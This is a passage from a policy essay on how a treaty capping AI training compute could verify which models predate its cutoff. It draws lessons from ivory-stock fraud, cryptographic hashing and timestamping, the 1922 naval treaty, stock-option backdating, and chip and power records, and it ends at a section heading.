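The tests also cast doubt on an earlier inspection. A CITES representative examined the Burundi stock in 1989 and concluded that most of it was old. The nine tusks tested came from elephants that had died between 1985 and 1988, only one to four years before the inspection. Even with the actual ivory to examine, the inspector may have greatly overestimated its age.

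Burundi tried for years to sell the stock. In 1991 it planned to issue certificates saying the tusks were acquired before CITES applied there. *Ivory Stocks in Burundi* (CITES, 2004) explains that this was arguably true, since the ivory had entered Burundi before the country joined the convention in 1988. But the members had recommended that the relevant date also take account of the country where the elephant had lived, and most of the tusks probably came from Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) or Tanzania, both long-standing members. The Secretariat refused to approve the export. The strength of Burundi's case depended on how the date was defined, as it does for the fictional developer whose model, Plover, is lawful under some rules and illegal under others.

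### European "antiques"

In 2018 the campaign group Avaaz commissioned a test of ivory on open sale in ten EU countries. Investigators bought 109 pieces and sent them to a radiocarbon laboratory at Oxford University. The sellers had either advertised the pieces as antiques from before 1947 or given no age. About 74 percent contained ivory from after 1947, and 19 percent contained ivory from after the international ban, according to Earth League International's *Illegal Ivory in Europe*. None of the pieces came with a government certificate, as Firstpost's *Traders are still selling illegal ivory openly across Europe, says study* reports, so selling the post-1947 ones was illegal.

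These results prove that sellers were offering new ivory as part of the legal trade. The share of fakes among all ivory sold as antique in Europe may differ from 74 percent, because the investigators chose pieces to cover different countries, prices and types of seller instead of taking a random sample. Not every seller had made a false claim about age, since some had made no claim.

The test also misses some fraud because it shows when a piece of ivory grew, which may be decades before the elephant died, as IFAW's *Wildlife Crime Prevention* points out. Cerling and colleagues had whole tusks and could sample the newest part, but a buyer with a carved bracelet usually doesn't know which part of the tusk it came from. If a poacher killed a forty-year-old elephant in 2010, a carver could make a bracelet from ivory that grew in 1985, and it would appear to predate the ban. Carbon dating a carved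 piece therefore shows only that the elephant died no earlier than the ivory grew, so the 19 percent is a minimum for the pieces tested.

Bomb carbon cannot distinguish ivory that grew in 1940 from ivory that grew in 1950, because both formed before the nuclear tests had much effect. Any piece that grew in the first few years after the 1947 limit could therefore have passed as an antique.

### How the law responded

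Governments mostly responded by restricting sales, which made a false date less useful. After Lo and Edwards published their findings, Hong Kong's government said it would review every licence and audit each piece of ivory, according to Save the Elephants' *Wildlife group says city's weak licensing system allows dealers to top up*. It later promised to end the trade within five years. In January 2018 the legislature passed a law ending the trade in stages. Almost all remaining sales became illegal at the end of 2021, except for antiques from before July 1925. Singapore banned domestic sales from 1 September 2021, according to NParks' *Five Facts About Ban of Domestic Trade in Elephant Ivory*.

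Britain announced its own ban in April 2018. The Independent's *Illegal ivory trade across Europe is driving elephants to extinction* describes it as covering ivory of any age, but the Ivory Act that Parliament passed later that year has a few exemptions. For example, owners may sell musical instruments made before 1975 if they are less than a fifth ivory, and other items made before 1947 if they are less than a tenth ivory. Owners must register them first. A seller can still lie about the date, but a solid ivory carving doesn't qualify for these exemptions, whatever date the seller gives.

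The European Commission issued stricter guidance at the end of 2021, advising member states to stop nearly all trade in raw ivory. Sellers of worked antiques now need certificates too. The old rule required papers for ivory from 1947 to 1990 but not for older ivory, so dishonest sellers had an incentive to claim that theirs was from before 1947.

It is hard to tell how much these laws helped elephants. Ivory seizures in 68 countries peaked in 2014 and 2015 and then declined, according to an analysis cited in a paper submitted to CITES. The decline began before the Hong Kong and British bans, so those bans cannot have started it. The number of seizures also depends on how hard customs officers look. The same paper cites a study suggesting that the illegal killing of elephants in southern, western and central Africa had eased little or even worsened since 2011.

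Some people doubt that legal stock was the main cause of poaching. IWMC (2021), a group that favours regulated wildlife trade, argues that bans on legal sales leave demand intact and raise black-market prices, which makes smuggling more profitable. The carbon tests also count against one argument for closing legal markets, that ivory from government stockpiles reaches the black market. Lesley Chesson, who worked on the 2016 study, said in the University of Washington's *Clues in poached ivory yield ages and locations of origin* (2016) that little or no ivory was getting there from those stockpiles. The Burundi tusks, which came from one of the 18 shipments in the two studies, are an exception.

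That finding concerns old ivory leaking out of storage, whereas the complaint about Hong Kong was that dealers used legal stock as cover for new ivory. If dealers sell fresh tusks under old licences, smuggled shipments will contain fresh tusks, as the researchers found.

The timing suggests that old stock alone cannot explain the poaching. Hong Kong had a large legal stock throughout the 1990s, when poaching was lower than before the ban. Knights and colleagues date the return of devastating poaching to 2008, when CITES allowed a special sale of African ivory to China and Japan. They attribute record demand to China's economic growth. Most plausibly, demand drove the poaching and the legal market made the poached ivory easier to sell. Nobody has measured how many elephants would have survived without the legal market.

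### Tusks and models compared

Some of these frauds are harder to commit with AI models than with ivory, and others are easier. None of these investigators wrote about AI, so the comparison below is an inference from the ivory record.

| | Ivory | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the material | Carbon-14 shows roughly when it grew | Weights do not age |
| Identity | People write a number on the surface | A hash identifies the exact file |
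| Alteration | Carving removes the number | Further training changes the hash |
| Effect of a sale | The stock gets smaller | The developer still has the model |
| Items to register | 118,884 tusks in 1986 | Probably hundreds of large models |

A tusk's age can be measured physically, but a tusk has no unique number, so officials had to write one on it in felt pen, which could be misread. Model weights can't be dated that way, but anyone can compute a hash from them to use as an identifier. If an official list of old models included a hash for each, Larkfield, the fictional developer that trained Heron after the cutoff, could not add Heron to its old stock the way the Hong Kong trader added new carvings, because Heron's hash would not match any on the list.

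Larkfield could do the same if the list gave only a total. Suppose an official recorded that Larkfield had four models above the limit at the cutoff, without saying which. Larkfield could retire the weakest one in September 2028 and put Heron in its place, and the total would still be four.

Post-training a model is much like carving a tusk, in that inspectors can no longer identify the result from the register. Unless they have another way to connect the new file to the old one, a developer could present any illegal model as an improved version of a legal one. Hong Kong's dealers could do the same with illegal ivory by saying that a carving came from a registered tusk.

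Hong Kong's stock figures at least gave investigators a reason for suspicion, because a shop's stock should shrink as it sells ivory. Using a model doesn't deplete it, so no count of sales or customers could reveal that Larkfield had replaced an old model with a new one. Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of a tusk, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place.

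Officials could examine each of a few hundred models far more closely than CITES could examine more than 100,000 tusks. They would still have to watch for a rush to register models before the deadline. Developers could hurry to list half-trained models or files that nobody had checked, just as dealers in 1986 moved illegal ivory to wherever they could register it.

Hong Kong originally planned to wait until the old ivory ran out. A treaty could not rely on the same approach for grandfathered AI models, because using a model does not use it up. The exemption would last until newer lawful models made the old model worthless or the treaty set an end date.

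## Registering models at the cutoff with hashes and timestamps

Larkfield had pre-trained its model Plover by the cutoff but had not released it, so it will need to prove that it had the pre-trained weights on 10 December 2027. It will not want to prove this by giving the weights to a competitor or a foreign government. If Larkfield deposits a hash of the weights file with outsiders before the cap takes effect, the hash can identify the exact file without revealing its contents.

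### How to register a secret model

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a model file of any size into a code of 64 digits and letters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same code.

Larkfield could register Plover in six steps:

1. Save the weights in a standard format. The same numbers in a different order would give a different hash, so the treaty has to fix the order, the number format and any notes inside the file.
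2. Add a long random number to the file and keep that number secret.
3. Compute the hash of the file and the random number together.
4. Do the same for other files, such as checkpoints and test results, and combine all the hashes into a single one, called the root.
5. Deposit the root with several bodies, for example an American authority, a Chinese one and a third elsewhere. Each records the time and signs a receipt.
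6. If anyone later challenges Plover's age, show an official the file and its random number. The official repeats the calculation and compares the result with the deposited root.

The random number prevents guessing. Nobody could guess a trillion weights, but without the random number, a competitor could guess the contents of a file that only states how much compute Larkfield used. They could hash "3 × 10^25 FLOP", then "4 × 10^25 FLOP", and so on until a code matched.

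Cryptographers call the result a commitment. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must reveal nothing about its contents, and nobody must be able to open it later to show different contents. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes commitments as a way to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then using another.

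The drawback of this secrecy is that if Larkfield loses the random number, nobody can check the deposit. For a model whose weights are already public, a plain hash is better, because anyone with a copy of the weights can check it.

### A small example

The structure that combines the hashes is a hash tree. A toy version with two-digit codes shows how it works. Suppose Larkfield's four files have these codes:

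| Position | File | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights from 10 December | 52 |
| 2 | Checkpoint from November | 18 |
| 3 | List of training data | 77 |
| 4 | Test results | 40 |

To combine two codes, multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. Codes 52 and 18 give 156 + 126 = 282, which becomes 82. Codes 77 and 40 give 231 + 280 = 511, which becomes 11. Finally, 82 and 11 give 246 + 77 = 323, so the root is 23, which is the only number Larkfield deposits.

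A year later, an official asks to see the data list. Larkfield hands over the list with its random number, plus the codes 40 and 82. The official hashes the list and gets 77, combines 77 with 40 to get 11, and combines 82 with 11 to get 23, which matches the root. The official has learned nothing about the weights. If Larkfield had altered the list so that its code became 78, the same steps would have ended in 44.

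With only a hundred possible codes, Larkfield could easily find an altered list that also gives the code 77. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes, which makes such a search infeasible. Proving that one file belongs to a tree of *N* files takes only about log₂ *N* extra codes, which is 2 for four files, 10 for 1,024 and 20 for about a million.

A tree can also help distinguish accidents from cheating. Cankaya points out in the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a failed hash check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a randomly flipped bit or faulty software. Larkfield could reduce this problem by splitting the weights into 2,000 pieces and hashing each one separately. If only one piece failed to match, a damaged disk would be a much better explanation than a new model, since training usually changes weights throughout the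 file.

### What a timestamp proves

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, the cryptographers who invented the best-known methods of digital timestamping, write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that a valid certificate shows that a document existed "in exactly its current form" at the stated time. For Plover, a certificate would be good evidence that the model existed by the stated time, which is all that a timestamp provides.

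A registered hash does not show who trained the model. Someone who stole a copy of Plover could register it too. *DAWN* (2019), a paper on detecting copied models, proposes that owners publish hashes on a public board and that the first to publish should count as the original owner. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) is more cautious and advises auditors in ownership disputes to also check training records, licences and release dates. Ownership matters less under a compute cap, because stealing a model does not change when it was trained.

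The timestamp does not show how much compute went into the model either. If Larkfield registers a claim that it used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the timestamped hash proves only that Larkfield had written the claim by then. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes a hash tree containing a developer's training settings, checkpoints and lists of data. Berghoff notes that a developer could still lie about the number of training steps between two checkpoints, and that an inspector could be sure of the number only by repeating the steps.

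The timestamp also doesn't show that the file is a trained model. To check that, an official has to run the file and see whether it can answer questions.

The file may also be much older than its timestamp, but this does not matter here because a developer who claims the exemption only has to show that the model predates the cutoff.

### From notebooks to Bitcoin

Inventors used to prove the date of an idea with a sewn notebook whose numbered pages left no room for later additions, or with a letter they mailed to themselves and never opened. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) argues that these methods work because tampering with paper leaves marks, whereas anyone can change a digital file without a trace.

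They first considered a service that keeps a dated copy of every file. Customers would lose their privacy, large files would be expensive to send and store, and the service might lose or damage them. It could also conspire with a customer to record a false date. Depositing hashes instead of files solves the privacy and size problems. If the service gives the customer a signed, dated receipt, it doesn't have to keep anything. But a dishonest service could still sign a false date.

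Their first solution was to link the receipts. Each one contains details of the receipt before it, and other customers keep the later ones. If a corrupt registrar tried to insert Heron into the records for December 2027, the receipts issued straight after that date would have to include Heron's details, but other developers would already hold receipts that did not. The registrar would have to forge a chain of receipts long enough to satisfy the most suspicious investigator.

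The second solution uses the hash to select witnesses from a large group. If a fraction ε of the group is dishonest and each timestamp needs *k* witnesses, a forger must try about (1/ε)^*k* hashes to find one that selects only dishonest people. With one in ten dishonest and ten witnesses, that is ten billion attempts. Larkfield could make each attempt with little computation by changing a random number, so a treaty would need many more than ten witnesses. Linking would probably suit a treaty better, since only a few official bodies are likely to take part.

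*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) added the hash tree, which combines many people's hashes into a single root hash. Somebody prints the root in a newspaper, which libraries keep on microfilm. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, later published its codes in the *New York Times*.

A treaty secretariat could close its register in the same way. On the day of the cutoff, it would combine the entries into one root hash and print it in newspapers in several countries. With 300 entries, each developer would need to keep only nine extra hashes to prove that its entry was on the list. If an official added Heron the following September, the recomputed root hash would no longer match the printed one.

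Timestamps can become unreliable if researchers break the method behind them. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper cited MD4 as a practical hash function that seemed reasonably secure, but cryptographers had broken it by the mid-1990s. Bayer and colleagues explain how to renew a timestamp with a stronger method before the old one fails. The new timestamp has to cover both the original file and its old certificate. Haber and Stornetta had wrongly thought that the certificate alone would be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement might have to last for decades, so Larkfield would have to keep Plover's original weights and might have to hash them again several times.

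Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in 2009, made it possible to timestamp a file without relying on a company or a newspaper. It records transactions in a chain of blocks, each containing a hash of the one before, and thousands of computers hold copies of the chain. Changing an old entry would require repeating the enormous computation behind every later block. The free service OpenTimestamps combines users' hashes and puts the result into a block.

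Gracia (2026) used hashes and timestamps to try to show that the plans for a study came before its results. The study, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often AI training datasets contain errors in laws, technical standards and scientific papers that official bodies have since corrected. Gracia wrote down each step in advance, hashed the plan with SHA-256 and anchored the hash in Bitcoin. The Bitcoin block came before the first results for four steps, but 5 to 22 minutes after them for three others. Gracia acknowledges that the study's own logs are the only evidence that those three plans came first.

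Those logs may well be accurate, but they come from the person whose claim they support, as Larkfield's logs would. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes but sometimes takes much longer, so a model Larkfield deposited at 11.55 p.m. on 31 December might end up in a block from 1 January. The treaty would have to state which record counts, and developers would be wise to deposit their models before the last hour.

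Gracia also changed a search rule after an early check failed but did not timestamp the new version, and the original timestamp could not cover the change. Similarly, a 10 December timestamp on Plover's weights does not cover the version that Larkfield finished on 20 January.

### What a register entry should contain

The minimum registration is a hash of the final weights. Other files would help inspectors connect those weights to a training history they could check. The selection below is inferred from the kinds of dispute a cap could cause.

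| Item | How it would help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Identify one exact file | The hash changes after any conversion or further training |
| Checkpoints | Let inspectors repeat part of the training | The developer must store many large files |
| Data list | Fixes what the developer says it used | The list may be false or incomplete |
| Claimed compute | Gives a figure to compare with chip and power records | It is only a claim |
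| Test results | Let inspectors check whether the model still behaves the same way | The developer may have invented them |

Test results are much more useful if an outsider produced them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists self-reported tests as the easiest kind to arrange but says they give very little confidence on their own.

Existing proposals for registers serve other purposes. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that national governments keep confidential databases of advanced models. Developers would register a model before deploying it and review the entry twice a year. An entry would describe the model's size, design, training compute, data, security and test results. These details would help a regulator understand a model, but they would not identify an exact file.

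McKernon and colleagues also set the registration threshold above the models then in use, so that existing models would not have to register. A compute cap instead needs a register that lists existing models and then closes to new ones. One part of their plan that would transfer well is the requirement that anyone who uses an advanced model check that it is registered. This would give cloud companies and large customers a reason to refuse Heron.

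The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to give the AI Office a report by the time a powerful model reaches the market, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The report covers the model's design, abilities, training method and data. This dated description could support a developer's account of an old model, but more than one model file can fit the same description.

Cankaya describes the scheme closest to what a cap would need. One example rule, for an agreement between rival states, would require developers to report models during and after training, and to commit every checkpoint and its training data to at least one independent body. The developer keeps the files and gives the other side only signed hashes. The other side can later demand that the developer load a random selection of the files into a secure computer that reports only what both sides have agreed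 to disclose.

Under such a rule, Plover's training would have produced a series of commitments between September and December 2027, dating each stage. A single deposit on 31 December would date only the end of training. If the rule continued after the cutoff, inspectors could also see which checkpoint Larkfield had started from in January.

Ordinary hashes show only whether two files are identical. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a different fingerprint for the weights, which would let a later inspector link a checkpoint to a recorded one by how close their numbers are, and uses ordinary hashes for other parts of the record. A register could usefully include this kind of fingerprint, but it would still need an exact hash to identify the grandfathered file.

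### Hashes or the weights themselves

A treaty could require developers to deposit the weights themselves. Officials could then confirm at once that each file was a trained model and not junk. Years later, they could compare the file with the model in use, even if the developer had lost its own copy or the random number used in making the hash.

The main objection to a central store is theft, since it would contain most of the world's strongest models, including some that their developers had never released. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a small drive. A stolen copy would be a genuine pre-cap model, so checking its age would not reveal the theft. Governments would also be reluctant to put military models in a store that a rival could inspect.

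If the register holds only hashes, a break-in would reveal little more than who had registered and when. But the developer has to keep the file safe, and officials know nothing about it until the developer shows it to them. A treaty should treat a timestamp as invalid if nobody can produce the matching document, as Haber and Stornetta do.

A visit could provide most of the benefits of both approaches. In December 2027, inspectors could go to Larkfield, watch a computer with no network connection compute Plover's hash, and ask the model a few hundred questions. They would take away the hash and the answers, while the weights stayed in the building. The register would then list a model that outsiders had seen working. With a few hundred models worldwide, this would be a lot of work but possible.

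### How developers could abuse the register

Junk hashes cannot help anyone backdate a model. Even if Larkfield deposited a million of them before the cutoff, the chance that Heron's hash would match one is about one in 10^71. Junk hashes could still waste officials' time and make it seem that more old models exist than do. A fee for each entry would probably be enough to discourage junk deposits.

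Names and descriptions are much easier to exploit. In December 2027 Larkfield could register "Heron, an unreleased language model, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP" without having trained anything, then train a model in July to fit the entry. Requiring more detail would not help much, because Larkfield could plan the design and size in advance and aim for the test scores it had promised. A register should treat a name only as a label for a hash.

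A developer could also register a training run's random starting weights, train them after the cutoff, and call the result an update of a registered model. Officials could prevent this by checking that each registered file is a trained model and by enforcing a limit on later training like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Because one root can cover any number of files, Larkfield could also include two data lists for the same model, one honest and one edited, and later show whichever suited it. Both would match the root. Giving each kind of file a fixed position in the tree prevents this, as in the toy example, where the data list is always third. The root depends on the order of the codes, so Larkfield could not move the edited list into third place afterwards.

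### Battleships listed by name

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a closed list can work. Five powers agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) lists 70 ships that the parties could keep, with the tonnage of each. The United States, the British Empire and Japan had to dispose of all their others, "built or building", with a few specified exceptions.

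After that, nobody needed to investigate when a shipyard had finished a ship. The USS *Washington* was nearly 76 percent complete when work stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the signing. The treaty did not let the United States keep the ship, so the navy used the hull for weapons tests and sank it in 1924, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*.

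Progress at the cutoff did not decide which ships survived. The *Washington* was launched in September 1921. Its sister ship, the *West Virginia*, followed on 19 November, a week after the conference opened, and still needed ten million dollars of work, as the Hokitika Guardian's *The Naval Ratio* (1921) reported. Yet the treaty let the United States finish the *West Virginia* but not the *Washington*.

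The reason was a dispute over a Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*. In February 1921 the British government expected Japan to complete it around mid-year, according to Hansard (1921), the record of debates in Parliament. The Americans wanted Japan to scrap it as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was already in service. The Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported that the United States gave way in December after a long meeting between American, Japanese and British negotiators.

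The others then wanted something in return. The naval history site Navy General Board says the dispute over whether the *Mutsu* was finished led the parties to permit five battleships beyond the original American proposal: the *Mutsu* itself, two American ships already under construction, and two British ships not yet begun.

Negotiators of a compute cap should expect similar bargaining over models that are half trained when talks begin. A closed list would at least settle those arguments before the cap took effect. The treaty also restricted changes to the ships on the list, much as a cap would limit post-training. With some exceptions, owners could add only protection against air and submarine attack, up to 3,000 tons per ship.

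A list of battleships could identify them by name alone because a navy could hardly build a new 33,800-ton ship in secret and pass it off as the *Mutsu*. A list of models needs hashes to be equally secure, because Larkfield could replace the file behind the name "Plover" in an afternoon.

### Stock options and the cost of delay

Any gap between the cutoff and the register's closing date gives developers time to train new models and register them as old. American companies exploited a similar gap when they gave executives stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares cost $50 today but $40 three weeks ago, a company can backdate the options to then and secretly give the executive an extra $10 per share.

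Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant, which could be more than a year after the supposed date. From that day they had to report within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used this change to test for backdating. (The first researcher's name has nothing to do with Larkfield's model.)

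They reasoned that companies choosing dates with hindsight would pick days when the share price was low, so prices would tend to fall before the official date and rise after it. They compared 1,647 grants made to chief executives of large companies before the change with 1,578 made after it. They left out grants that companies appeared to make on the same date each year, and adjusted the returns for wider market movements.

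Before the change, shares fell by an average of 5.6 percent in the 30 trading days up to the grant, then rose by 3.7 percent in the next 30. Afterwards, both figures were about 1 percent. In a wider sample of 3,735 grants from after the change, the pattern disappeared when executives reported within one day of the grant and was strongest when they reported at least four days after it. If executives had just been good at predicting share prices, the pattern should not have depended on how quickly they reported.

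Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was, using 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies. For each grant they compared the share's return in the 20 trading days after the official date with its return in the 20 days before. Without manipulation, the later return should be lower about half the time. Suppose a fraction *p* of grants are manipulated and all of those show a higher return afterwards. The fraction with a lower return, *q*, is then half of the honest grants:

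*q* = ½(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1 − 2*q*

For example, if 38.5 percent of grants have a lower return afterwards, an estimated 23 percent are manipulated. The main results cover grants at the market price that did not follow a yearly schedule.

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 10.0% |
| After the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
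| After the rule, reported late | 19.9% |

In a separate estimate for grants that executives reported within one day, the figure was 0.3 percent. The method cannot identify which grants had false dates, and it also counts other tricks, such as granting options just before good news. But prompt filing does not prevent those other tricks, so the low figure for prompt reports suggests that most of the manipulation was backdating.

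The rule probably did not cause all of the fall from 23 to 10 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options* lists three other regulatory changes that may have reduced backdating, two of them announced by the end of 2004, and the scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made investors more suspicious. The difference between prompt and late reports may also partly reflect who chose to report promptly, since honest executives had no reason to wait. Even so, both studies found more signs of false dates where there was more time to choose one.

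The deadline also needed enforcement. Executives reported only 66 percent of grants on time in the last months of 2002, and 87 percent by 2005. If late reports carry little penalty, anyone willing to miss the deadline can still backdate.

The register must close sooner after the cutoff than a developer could train a model it would have reason to backdate. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to list their large chip clusters. If a register of models stayed open that long after the cutoff, 10,000 H100s would be enough to train Heron twice. With 100,000 H100s, Larkfield could train it once in about six days, so even a one-week grace period would be too long.

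The register should therefore close at the moment of the cutoff. This is practical because a computer that reads a gigabyte per second can hash a two-terabyte model in about half an hour, and one root hash can cover every checkpoint on a company's disks. Developers could then have months to supply descriptions and receive inspectors, since the root hash would already have fixed which files they could present.

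A strict deadline would still penalize some honest developers, as the 1986 ivory deadline penalized some honest people in Djibouti. Opening the register well before the cutoff would reduce that risk. A developer could deposit a new root every week. If it then missed the final deadline, it would lose the exemption only for what it had produced since its last deposit.

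## Compute records before and after the cutoff

A registered hash can prove that Larkfield had a particular file by the cutoff, but not how much computing produced it. Some honest developers will also have failed to register a hash in time. Records of what AI chips were doing can help in both cases. Records from before the cutoff can show whether a developer could have trained the model it claims to have trained, and later records can show whether anyone could have trained a new one.

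### The arithmetic of a claimed run

The compute used in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

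Suppose Larkfield says it trained Heron on 20,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of 990 teraFLOP per second, which is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole cluster performs

20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Heron took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the run would have lasted about 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days. If Larkfield finished on 1 November 2027, as it claims, it must have started by 20 August.

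The result depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, so their training times are 40 percent as long as those given here. Their draft counts the higher of two totals, the equivalent 16-bit operations or the operations performed, so a developer can't reduce its official total by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

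An inspector can also estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one), counting only the weights the model uses for that token. If Heron uses all of its 400 billion weights for each token and Larkfield trained it on 21 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the data list contained only 10 trillion tokens, pre-training would account for less than half of the 73 days, and Larkfield would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest.

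### One model for each chip-hour

This arithmetic can show that a claim is false, but not that it is true. If Larkfield had only 5,000 H100s in 2027, training Heron would have taken 292 days, too long for the autumn run it claims. If Larkfield had 20,000, it could have trained Heron in those months, but it could also have used the chips to answer customers' questions or train something else.

The check becomes much stronger if inspectors credit each chip-hour to only one model. Larkfield pre-trained Plover between 15 September and 10 December 2027. If Plover took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it needed about 10,200 H100s throughout those 86 days. Suppose delivery records show that Larkfield had 25,000 H100s that autumn:

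| Period in 2027 | Chips for Plover | Chips for Heron, as claimed | Total needed | Chips available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August – 14 September | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| 15 September – 1 November | 10,200 | 20,000 | 30,200 | 25,000 |
| 2 November – 10 December | 10,200 | 0 | 10,200 | 25,000 |

For almost seven weeks, the two models would have needed 5,200 more chips than Larkfield had. A single total for the whole period would not show this shortage, because the models needed 56 million chip-hours between them and Larkfield had 67 million. Inspectors therefore need daily or weekly records.

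A developer with spare chips could still pass. Larkfield might also record a large "failed run" in autumn 2027, then claim a year later that the run had succeeded and produced Heron. To prevent this, the register could require developers to list every large job on their chips, including failures, and to deposit a hash of the list at the cutoff. Larkfield would then have to explain why it had listed a working model as a failure. None of the existing drafts includes this rule.

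### Why outside estimates are unreliable

Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be badly wrong, which limits their use to inspectors checking Larkfield's figure for Heron. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN notes that this figure includes post-training.

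Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. According to a note published by Willison (2025), the company got in touch after an article appeared and explained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Anthropic wants the threshold for regulating large developers' models lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so McCandlish's statement does not look like an attempt to escape regulation. But the statement covers most models, not all, and a reply to backslashN's post suggests that the strongest Claude models may well have used more compute.

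One reason for the errors is that a model's abilities are a poor guide to its training compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Someone who saw only the final scores could easily conclude that each version came from a bigger pre-training run than the last.

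An overestimate could make an honest developer look dishonest. If outsiders thought that a model like Heron took 10^26 FLOP, they would calculate that 20,000 H100s needed 146 days and dismiss a truthful account of a 73-day run as impossible. An overestimate could also lead inspectors to look for too many hidden chips, because a secret run that takes half the expected compute needs only half as many. Outside estimates are good enough to raise questions, but an inspector needs the developer's own records to settle them.

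### Business records from before the cap

The most informative record of a training run is usually the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The log can show which chips a job used, when the job started and stopped, and who launched it. But the developer can easily alter the log, because it is stored on the developer's own computers.

Forging convincing records of a large training run takes more work than changing a date, because such runs are interrupted often. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, Larkfield's log for Heron should contain about 700 interruptions. Each broken part should also appear in repair tickets and in the supplier's warranty records, which Larkfield does not control. AI systems can now easily write a year of consistent logs and emails, so records held by other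 companies matter more than the amount of detail in Larkfield's files.

Delivery records are especially useful for this reason. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments use chip distributors' sales records to find clusters, and the same records could limit what a developer can claim. For example, Larkfield cannot have trained Heron in August 2027 on chips that arrived in December.

If Larkfield rented its chips, the cloud company has its own copies of the invoices. *Training Compute Thresholds* lists this as an advantage of regulating by compute, because a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing trade secrets. An invoice shows how many chips Larkfield rented and for how long, but not what it ran on them. Some cloud companies also own large stakes in the developers they serve, and a company with billions invested in Larkfield would not be a neutral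 witness.

Power bills offer a similarly limited check. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 20,000 of them would use about 49 gigawatt-hours in 73 days. The electricity company has its own meter readings, and if they show a third of that amount, the run did not happen there as described. Matching readings show only that the chips were busy, and they could have been serving customers instead of training a model.

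Staff can tell inspectors what the chips were used for. Inspectors could interview the engineers separately and ask about details that a rehearsed story might leave out, such as which failure caused the longest delay. Former employees who now work for a competitor would be the best witnesses, because current employees may own shares that would lose much of their value if Heron became illegal.

Nobody was inspecting Larkfield when it made these records, so it could have falsified them at the time or altered them later. Records made under inspection are better because an outsider receives them, or at least their hashes, before the developer knows what it will want to prove.

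A developer could start keeping such records before any treaty requires them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its computing in chip-hours. Each entry would give the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the time, and entries for research would also identify the code and data. The company would estimate how much of its capacity stood idle and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

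Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute from research to serving customers, and they do not discuss backdating. But if Larkfield had published these reports throughout 2027, it would have had to fit Heron's compute into figures it had already released. Dean and Larsen warn that their basic version would not withstand a determined cheat, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

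For a developer running 100,000 H100s for a year, 6 percent is still about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train Heron one and a half times.

### Nuclear audits of past production

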